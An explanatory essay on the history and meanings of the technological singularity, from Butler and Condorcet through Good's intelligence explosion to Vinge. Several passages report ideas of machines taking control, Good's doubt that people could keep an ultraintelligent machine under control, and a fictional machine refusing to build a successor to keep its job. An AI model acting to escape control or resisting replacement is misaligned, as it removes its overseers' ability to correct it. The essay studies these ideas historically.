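# The Technological Singularity: Origins, Arguments and Spread of an Idea

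## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which people can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because machines smarter than people have taken over invention. Some versions add that people will merge with these machines. The idea has nineteenth-century forerunners, such as "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper article by the English writer Samuel Butler. The term dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. After that, mainly mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, until the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2026 several heads of technology companies, among them Sam Altman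 of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that the singularity had begun. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by the word, which writers have used for several quite different claims.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. In the simplest case, the function has no finite value there. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0.

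Physicists found the same problem in the equations of gravity. A star that collapses far enough becomes a black hole. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) explains that an observer who followed the matter in would see it crushed to "indefinitely high density". On the way, the observer would cross the horizon, a surface that not even light can cross from the inside. At the singularity in the centre, according to the physicist Stephen Hawking (quoted by the Long Now Foundation), "our ability to predict the future would break down".

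The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied this image to human history. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which compares the arrival of intelligences greater than ours to the centre of a black hole. The horizon would arguably have been a better comparison, since his point was that nobody could see past their arrival. Readers who know the word from mathematics tend to expect a quantity that goes to infinity, which has led to a good deal of confusion.

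### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. He focused mainly on three groups of meanings, a division he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. The best-known statement of this division is a blog post by Yudkowsky (2007), the AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky described the groups as schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

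Accelerating change is the view that technological progress speeds up because advances help produce further advances. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, yet people still expect about as much change as they have already lived through. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil is the leading advocate of this view.

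Vinge used "singularity" to mean an event horizon. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded". Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and human brains produced all of its technology. On this view, once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. Altman used the same image in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that we had already passed the event horizon.

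The third meaning, the intelligence explosion, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and machines far surpass human ability before they reach any physical limit.

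AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to cover research done almost entirely by people with a little help from AI, research done entirely by AI systems, and cases where the gains soon peter out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can be well under way without any sign of an intelligence explosion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Even this definition is disputed. Ord notes that the AI researcher François Chollet would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of how many it already has. Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, and the word has replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" as the ordinary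 term.

The three core claims are compatible. If technology speeds up its own progress, it produces smarter-than-human minds sooner; those minds can improve themselves further; and the result would look very strange to anyone alive now. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should be faster than Moore's law predicts once machines do the inventing. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, because anyone who says that machines will rise to superintelligence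 at transistor speed is making a detailed prediction about a period that is unpredictable under the event-horizon claim.

Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when the singularity would start, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. This was consistent with his view that no one can foresee what follows the singularity, because estimating when it will start doesn't require knowing what happens afterward. A forecast that goes on to describe what happens afterward contradicts that view.

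Taken literally, the strong event-horizon claim looks the weakest of the three. A player who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still be confident of losing. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly argues that we can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will want. And if the future were absolutely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to prepare for it in one way rather than another.

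Long-run data on economic growth or the price of computing bear on accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute the other two claims. A huge acceleration is also possible without an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software copies of human brains, which doubles in size every few months even though nothing in it is smarter than a person. Some authors avoid the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside "the miscellaneous notions" grouped under it and wrote about machine intelligence instead.

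### Merging with machines

A fourth claim, often made alongside these three, is that people will merge with their machines, through brain-computer interfaces (devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer) or by copying their minds into software. Kurzweil expects this as part of the singularity, while Vinge saw it as one of several ways to get there. Vinge listed computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the use of tools to raise human intelligence "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI.

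The claim about merging is logically independent of the others. In Good's scenario, the explosion leaves human intelligence far behind without anyone merging with machines. Conversely, an implant that lets a paralysed patient type joins a brain to a computer without speeding up technology. Merging would, however, change what the event horizon means. If people were among the minds that grew smarter, they might later understand a future that they can't understand now.

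### Three growth curves

Much of the argument about speed is over which curve progress follows. If x is some measure of technology, dx/dt is the rate at which it grows.

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its size. In the simplest case, dx/dt = x, the quantity doubles every 0.69 units of time. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

The simplest equation for hyperbolic growth is dx/dt = x². Doubling x now quadruples the rate. A square can arise when two growing quantities multiply each other, for instance when there are more researchers and each has better tools. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = t, where x0 is the starting value, and therefore x = x0/(1 − x0·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/x0, where x becomes infinite. Starting from 1, x reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling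 takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit before t = 1.

Logistic growth begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K, for example because there are only so many useful facts to discover. One form is dx/dt = x(1 − x/K). While x is small the bracket is close to 1 and hardly matters; as x nears K the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. Here are the three curves with a starting value of 1 and a logistic ceiling of 1,000:

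| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2.71 |
| 5 | 148 | – | 129 |
| 10 | 22,026 | – | 957 |

With realistic measurement error, someone with data only up to t = 1 could not tell the exponential curve from the logistic one, so an exponential record, however long, cannot by itself rule out a ceiling. The extropians, an early branch of transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits), once took a rival definition of the singularity from the logistic curve. They defined it as the moment when progress is fastest and about to slow down, which is at about t = 6.9 in the table's example. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no argument for why the moment should matter.

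Exponential and hyperbolic growth both follow the equation dx/dt = x^r. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1, in which case x becomes infinite in a finite time. Even at r = 1.01, starting from 1, x becomes infinite at t = 100. Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. Ord's example is dx/dt = x·log(x), which, starting from 2, gives about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

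When a growth formula gives infinity at some critical date, that date is best read as the latest moment by which the model must have failed, not as a forecast that anything will be infinite. Newton's law of gravity has a similar limit. Under the law, the pull between two points grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks to zero, but real bodies have a size and collide first, so the law applied to points stops describing them. Growth models leave out energy, materials and the time it takes to build things, and near the critical date at least one of these omissions must start to matter. In Ord's example, each round of AI designing better AI takes some minimum time, whether a month or a minute. Only finitely many rounds then fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so x stays finite however large the gains per round.

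The model can still be useful before then. Ord notes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. Sandberg would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, and he complains that economists often choose equations that rule out explosive growth. He also thinks that critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing physical can be infinite are arguing against a view that few people, if any, hold. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in 1985 in which AI researchers speed up computing and the formula becomes infinite within years. But the event-horizon claim doesn't depend on a particular curve, and the strong form of accelerating change usually assumes only exponential growth.

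The main texts, with the meaning that each uses, are these:

| Year | Author and text | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Machines develop far faster than living things and will come to dominate people | Forerunner of accelerating change |
| 1958 | Ulam, tribute to von Neumann | Progress seems to approach a point beyond which human affairs cannot go on as before | Accelerating change, with a hint of event horizon |
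| 1965 | Good, *Speculations* | A machine that outdoes people at everything will design still better machines | Intelligence explosion |
| 1983 | Vinge, *Omni* article | Greater intelligences will take the world beyond human understanding | Event horizon |
| 1985 | Solomonoff, model of AI progress | AI that does AI research makes growth run to infinity on paper | Intelligence explosion |
| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Superhuman intelligence will probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Event horizon, mixed with the other two |
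| 2005 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Accelerating change, with merging |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky, blog post | The word covers three claims whose strong forms conflict | Separates all three |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Machine intelligence could far exceed the human kind | Intelligence explosion, without the word "singularity" |
| 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | The takeoff has started | Event horizon in name, accelerating change in substance |
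| 2026 | Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Self-improvement can outpace any exponential without heading for infinity | Intelligence explosion |

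## Who first argued that machines would overtake their makers?

Samuel Butler seems to have been the first to argue in print, in 1863, that machines would overtake people. He did not include the claim that later made the idea persuasive, that machines would design their own successors better than people can. Outside fiction, I. J. Good seems to have been the first to publish that claim, in a 1959 report for IBM. Historians of the singularity name several other forerunners, from the Marquis de Condorcet to John von Neumann. These forerunners often contributed less than later writers have said.

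### Progress without machines

The earliest candidate is Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and revolutionary. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) credits him with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, a view of history as accelerating, and predictions that singularity writers made again two centuries later.

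The model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each member of a group judges whether a statement is true, and is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. With p = 0.4, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. So Condorcet needed voters who were well informed and thought for themselves. According to Prasad, this is why he wanted schooling for everyone and preferred voting by post to large meetings, where factions form.

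Prasad then describes a feedback loop. When groups judge better, they teach better, which raises p. They also develop better technology and medicine, which raises the number of people. Both changes improve the next round of judgements. He finds support in the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which Condorcet wrote while hiding from arrest during the Terror. Condorcet held that progress in science improves education and that better education advances science. He pointed out that an ordinary student leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He expected the average human life to keep lengthening forever and hoped education might improve the physical constitution on which the mind depends.

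Prasad defines an intelligence explosion very broadly, as accelerating knowledge and technology that radically change humanity. Condorcet qualifies under that definition, and he certainly described accelerating change. The claim about the mathematical model is much weaker. Prasad gives the name "Condorcet's singularity" to the limit of 1 in the jury theorem. A probability cannot go above 1, so the curve flattens as it approaches the limit and looks more like logistic growth than an explosion. The limit also concerns the size of the group, and the theorem has no variable for time. Prasad assembles the feedback loop from several of Condorcet's works and writes no equation for it. Condorcet had promised proofs in a larger book but died in prison before he could write it.

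Judging a statement also differs from inventing one, because a majority can only vote on a statement that somebody has already thought of. In another paper, *Back to the Future*, Prasad assumes that an intelligence explosion requires many beliefs to become far more certain within a short time. That may be true, but a society could meet this condition by carefully checking its old beliefs, without having any new ideas. Condorcet also expected people to improve, not to be overtaken by something else. He is a forerunner of the ideas of accelerating change and transhumanism, but hardly of the intelligence explosion.

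### Machines as a rival species

Samuel Butler was running a sheep station in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his article "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of nature alongside plants and animals. He thought their progress from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, was far faster than that of any living thing. He argued that people drove this evolution by keeping the better machines, giving them more power to regulate themselves, and feeding and repairing them. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would end up as dependent on machines as horses and dogs are on people. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, people's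 servitude to machines had already begun.

He expanded the article into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel set in a country that banned machinery after a professor persuaded people to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. To the objection that machines have little consciousness, the professor replies that molluscs have little too, and that machines are changing much faster. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help, he replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. Another Erewhonian argues that machines are merely extra limbs, so that a man with a spade has lengthened his forearm. The physicist J. D. Bernal took that idea much further in 1929.

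Butler's argument does not include a machine that invents. People improve his machines, so progress is limited by how fast people can think, and a better steam engine did not make anyone much better at designing the next one. He therefore gave a reason to expect machines to overtake us, but no reason to expect progress to speed up once they had. It is also hard to tell how seriously he meant the argument. Some reviewers took the chapters on machines as a joke mocking Darwin, which Butler denied.

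The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration, but his argument did not involve thinking machines. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, a chapter called "A Law of Acceleration" starts from the world's coal output, which by his rough estimate had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He supposed that at this rate an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power.

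In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", written in 1909 and published after his death, Adams divided history into phases and proposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17½ years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase would then last about four years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the later phases would take 20 and 4½ years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

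The rule behind the second date doesn't work, although the date looks eerie today. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. In months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, the electric phase would last 60 and the ethereal phase about 8, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, four years before Adams wrote the essay. The rule also has no end point, and the series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped there. If we keep taking square roots in years, the phases last 300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, approaching one year each, so their total length grows without limit.

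### Turing expects the machines to take control

Electronic computers existed by 1951, so Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out their theory before the war, could argue from actual machines. In a Manchester lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he described how a computer might learn from experience. He said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He ended by referring his audience to *Erewhon* for how this might happen.

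Turing returned to the subject that year in a BBC radio talk. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes him asking where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. Turing answered that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

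Turing imagined machines that improve by learning, which was an advance on Butler. He expected them to overtake people because they would live longer and could pool what they know. Those would give them a steady advantage, but he did not say that a clever machine could build a cleverer one. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) did not say so either in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He observed that engines had long given people physical power far beyond that of their own muscles, and asked whether machines could likewise surpass the human brain. He hoped to show that such machines were possible. His analogy with muscle leaves out the possibility, peculiar to intelligence, that a machine's superiority to its maker could help it build a better machine, because an engine that is stronger than its maker does not make the next engine stronger.

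### The conversation with von Neumann

Many accounts credit the mathematician John von Neumann with inventing the idea of the singularity, or at least the term. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by Ulam (1958), his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled one of their conversations, which had centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that this seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

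Ulam gave no date or place for the conversation. He did not put the sentence describing it in quotation marks, although the sentence before it quotes von Neumann directly, worrying that future generations may lose interest in pure science. The sentence mentions technology and ways of life, but not computers or any kind of machine intelligence.

Ulam had settled on the wording by December 1957. He sent a draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor, and explained that he had written it quickly to meet a deadline. The draft is in the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) and contains the sentence exactly as he later printed it. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

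If Ulam meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense, he chose a very particular image. The term belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number z is a point on a plane, so it can approach zero from any direction. The function 1/z is simple near zero, because its size grows without limit whichever way z comes in. Mathematicians call such a point a pole. The function e^(1/z) behaves quite differently:

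- From the right, it explodes. At z = 0.1 it equals e^10, or about 22,000, and at z = 0.05 it is about 485 million.
- From the left, it vanishes. At z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and at z = −0.05 about 0.000000002.
- From directly above or below, along the imaginary axis, its size is always exactly 1, but its value runs round a circle faster and faster.

The function e^(1/z) has no limit at zero, not even infinity. In any disc around zero, however small, it takes every complex value except zero infinitely many times. This is a case of a theorem by the French mathematician Émile Picard. Someone who knows only that z is extremely close to zero therefore knows almost nothing about the function's value.

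Read this way, the phrase suits a future that nobody can predict much better than it suits growth toward infinity, for which a pole would be the obvious picture. But we cannot tell how strictly Ulam meant it, since "essential" is also an ordinary English word and he put "some" in front of it. Ulam liked such metaphors. On the next page he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. The draft has "analytic prolongation" there, so Ulam was still revising his mathematical metaphors as the memoir went to press. The word "singularity" may also have been his own.

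The obituary is good evidence that Ulam and von Neumann discussed accelerating technology and that at least one of them compared its outcome to a singularity, since Ulam knew von Neumann very well and had little reason to make the conversation up. But Ulam was paraphrasing, so the obituary is poor evidence that von Neumann coined the term. Prasad writes that people quoted von Neumann as claiming that progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity". This treats the paraphrase as a quotation and assumes that the word was meant in its mathematical sense.

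The obituary is no evidence that von Neumann foresaw an intelligence explosion. His work could have led him to the idea, since he designed computers and was working on a general theory of automata when he fell ill. But in his 1955 *Fortune* essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", he attributed the coming crisis to the earth becoming too small for weapons and industries of ever greater reach. Vinge observed in 1993 that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

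### How Good arrived at the explosion

I. J. Good was a Cambridge mathematician who came to know Turing because he played chess very well. According to the documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the British chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited Good to the code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park about a year after the war began. Good served there as Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. The code-breakers used captured messages to work out which settings of the German cipher machines were improbable, and they built some of the first electronic computers to speed up the search. Off duty, Good and Turing played chess and Go and talked about intelligent machines.

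Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks that Good gave in 1962, after IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good's own publications show that the idea is older. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior once it could do its own programming.

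The full idea appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM report based on a lecture that Good gave in December 1958. Most of the report is a fairly sceptical discussion of Rosenblatt's work. On the last page, Good supposes that someone has built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and uses it to design a better one. He writes that an "explosion" will then clearly occur, and that people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work.

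He added that the outcome could be a Utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near a "critical size", a term that, like "explosion", suggests nuclear physics. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore recommended that researchers keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because gradual success there would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

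Good set out the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter in a book of speculations that he edited. He argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby but only a million of them to develop the human form. A machine with the potential of a baby would then cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

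Much of the chapter concerns politics. The machines would eliminate disease and design efficient robots, causing overpopulation and unemployment, so they would also have to give good advice on both problems. Good wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians built the first two, he suggested, the machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

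### The paper of 1965

Good based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles and the other in January 1963 at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He finished the first draft that April. The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

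Good never properly argued for the claim in his opening sentence. He came closest when he wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and suspects he was also influenced by the war years, when he had seen machines help to save a country. That is a reasonable guess. Taken literally, the opening sentence also implies that building the machine early is the safe course, which is hard to reconcile with Good's remark in 1959 that the same machine might exterminate us.

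Good's paper describes the intelligence explosion in a single paragraph near the beginning. Its longest section, some twenty of the fifty-eight pages, is about the human brain. Good started from a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that neurons that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections until they form a "cell assembly", which can sustain its own activity and corresponds to a thought. Good divided assemblies into subassemblies, smaller groups of neurons that many assemblies share. A subassembly can be active without the person being aware of it, and it may stay active after the whole assembly has fallen quiet. This was meant to explain recall. Each clue activates some subassemblies, and the assembly that contains enough of them comes to mind, so people can recognise a cow from quite different sets of features on different occasions. Good treated recall as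 a statistical search and connected it with the mathematics of retrieving documents by index terms.

Good applied the same theory to meaning, which he saw as a way of saving space. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need a hundred entries for each proposition and 10,000 links (100 × 100) between each pair it associated. A brain that stored meanings would need one entry for each proposition and one link for each pair. He said the hundred was a pure guess, but the saving in space explains why we remember what a book told us and forget the words. An ultraintelligent machine would have to save space in the same way.

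Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network working alongside an ordinary computer. The cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, and he doubted that faster components alone could make up for a lack of parallelism. The machine's designers would not need a complete theory of meaning, because the network could learn meanings as a child does, through reward and punishment. He proposed a learning rule in which each artificial synapse has a small probability of becoming one step stronger when it contributes to a success, and a small probability of becoming one step weaker when it has gone unused for some time. Although his plan to connect the neurons with millions of tiny radio transmitters did not work out, neural networks running on highly parallel hardware turned out to be a good guess.

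Good also made a partly joking economic argument for building an ultraintelligent machine. He took from an economist named Carter the estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and called that sum a "keynes". An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Simulating all the neurons of a human brain at $10 each would cost about $100 billion, and Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, without seeing the machine first. On his figures a millikeynes is a billionth of the machine's value, so the investment would break even with a one in a billion chance of success. This supports building the machine only if its value is positive. If it might instead cause a loss of that size, the same small probability is an equally good argument against building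 it.

The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

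### "Unquestionably"

The famous paragraph takes only a few lines. Here is the argument in steps, with a premise that Good did not state marked as such:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
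4. *Unstated:* the better machines can design better ones again, and the gains neither run into a ceiling nor shrink so quickly that the series levels off.
5. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

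Good's definition and his remark about design are enough for one round of improvement, but not for an explosion. If people built the machine by doing their best, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. But if the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors gain 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, every machine designs a better one and none reaches 200. If each machine instead scores 50% higher than the one before, the tenth successor scores almost 5,800. Good's stated premises are consistent with both cases. The rounds must also be fairly quick, since improvements that took a century each would hardly count as an explosion.

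Good knew about this gap. The 1962 chapter also uses the word "unquestionably", but two pages later he considered the possibility of "a ceiling to the intelligence of machines". In that case, he thought, the best hope for explosive progress would be to breed human geniuses. He thought it only "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In a note he added that a brain with too many neurons, natural or artificial, might have organisational problems it could not overcome and become mentally unbalanced, much as companies and countries can grow too large. An editor of the book added the objection that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. None of this reappears in the famous paragraph. Whether the missing premise is true has since become the central dispute about intelligence explosions.

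In the same paragraph, Good also assumed that a machine able to design a better one would do so. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. As he acknowledged, fiction writers had reached the idea before scientists. John W. Campbell wrote in the 1930s about machines that build better machines.

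Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso about docility and the opening claim about survival. When Good repeated in his conclusions that the machine would be the last invention that man need make, he also left out the proviso and did not mention control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. The proviso relies on the machine to explain how to control it, rather than telling people to work that out before switching it on. But a machine that can be trusted to answer honestly is already under control in the way that matters most. Good's 1959 advice, to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, was more useful.

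### Good changes his mind

Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed in Virginia for the rest of his life. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went there to talk to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat a copy of a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read the note out at the ceremony.

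Good wrote the note in the third person. He quoted the first sentence of his paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

Barrat is the only source for this, but he reproduces the passage at some length and says how he got it, and nothing in it conflicts with what Good had published. Barrat had counted Good among the optimists and calls the note a U-turn. Given Good's earlier writings, it looks more like a change in how likely he thought a bad outcome was. In 1959 he had named extermination as one of two possible outcomes, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value was positive or negative. He did not retract any step of his argument for an intelligence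 explosion, but he gave up hope that governments would cooperate. In 1962 he had wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, and by 1998 he no longer believed that competing countries would hold back long enough to keep control of theirs.

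## How did science fiction and Vernor Vinge give the idea its name?

Science-fiction writers imagined machines that build better machines well before Good published his argument, but they had no name for the outcome and no particular reason to think it was close. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) gave it a name and offered a reason to expect it soon. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and for years wrote fiction mostly in the summer and at Christmas. He came to the idea when he wanted to write realistic stories about the far future and found that he couldn't.

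### Two earlier stories

John W. Campbell published "The Last Evolution" in 1932, when he was 22. Invaders from space attack a solar system where people and thinking machines live on good terms. The people die out during the war. The machines design better machines and finally beings of pure energy, which defeat the invaders. The narrator, an outdated machine, expects its own kind to disappear soon. Campbell had already imagined the succession of machines designing better machines that Good later argued for, and he treated the end of humanity as a natural step in evolution. But readers can follow events throughout, because the narrator can describe even the final beings and what they do.

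The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made the superior mind much harder to follow in "Golem XIV" (1973, enlarged in 1981). The American military builds a series of computers to plan its strategy, but one of them, Golem, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists on philosophy instead. Golem has to simplify itself to be understood. It describes minds as existing on separate levels, with gaps between them that communication cannot cross. In the end it stops talking, and nobody knows why. This limit on human understanding is close to the event horizon that Vinge later described. But Lem's story has no singularity, because life outside the lecture hall goes on much as before.

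### The sequel that nobody could write

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, according to the Hugo Book Club Blog's *A tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). *Analog*, which Campbell then edited, printed it in March 1966. The story's hero is a chimpanzee called Norman Simmons. Scientists have operated on his brain and linked it by radio to a computer, and he accidentally gains access to the United States government's main database.

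A chimpanzee was a convenient choice because readers can still follow a chimpanzee with a database in his head. A clever human with the same link would be smarter than both the reader and the author. According to an often-repeated account, Campbell rejected such a story from Vinge, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that a character is brilliant, and can spend a month on an answer that the character gives in a second, but can't write down a thought that the author is incapable of having.

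Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, and that what followed superhuman AI would be unintelligible. A black hole seemed to him a good comparison because, in general relativity, only a few kinds of information about it ever reach the outside. He thought the term was the only thing he said on the panel that made a special difference, since the idea of superhuman AI went back at least to the 1950s.

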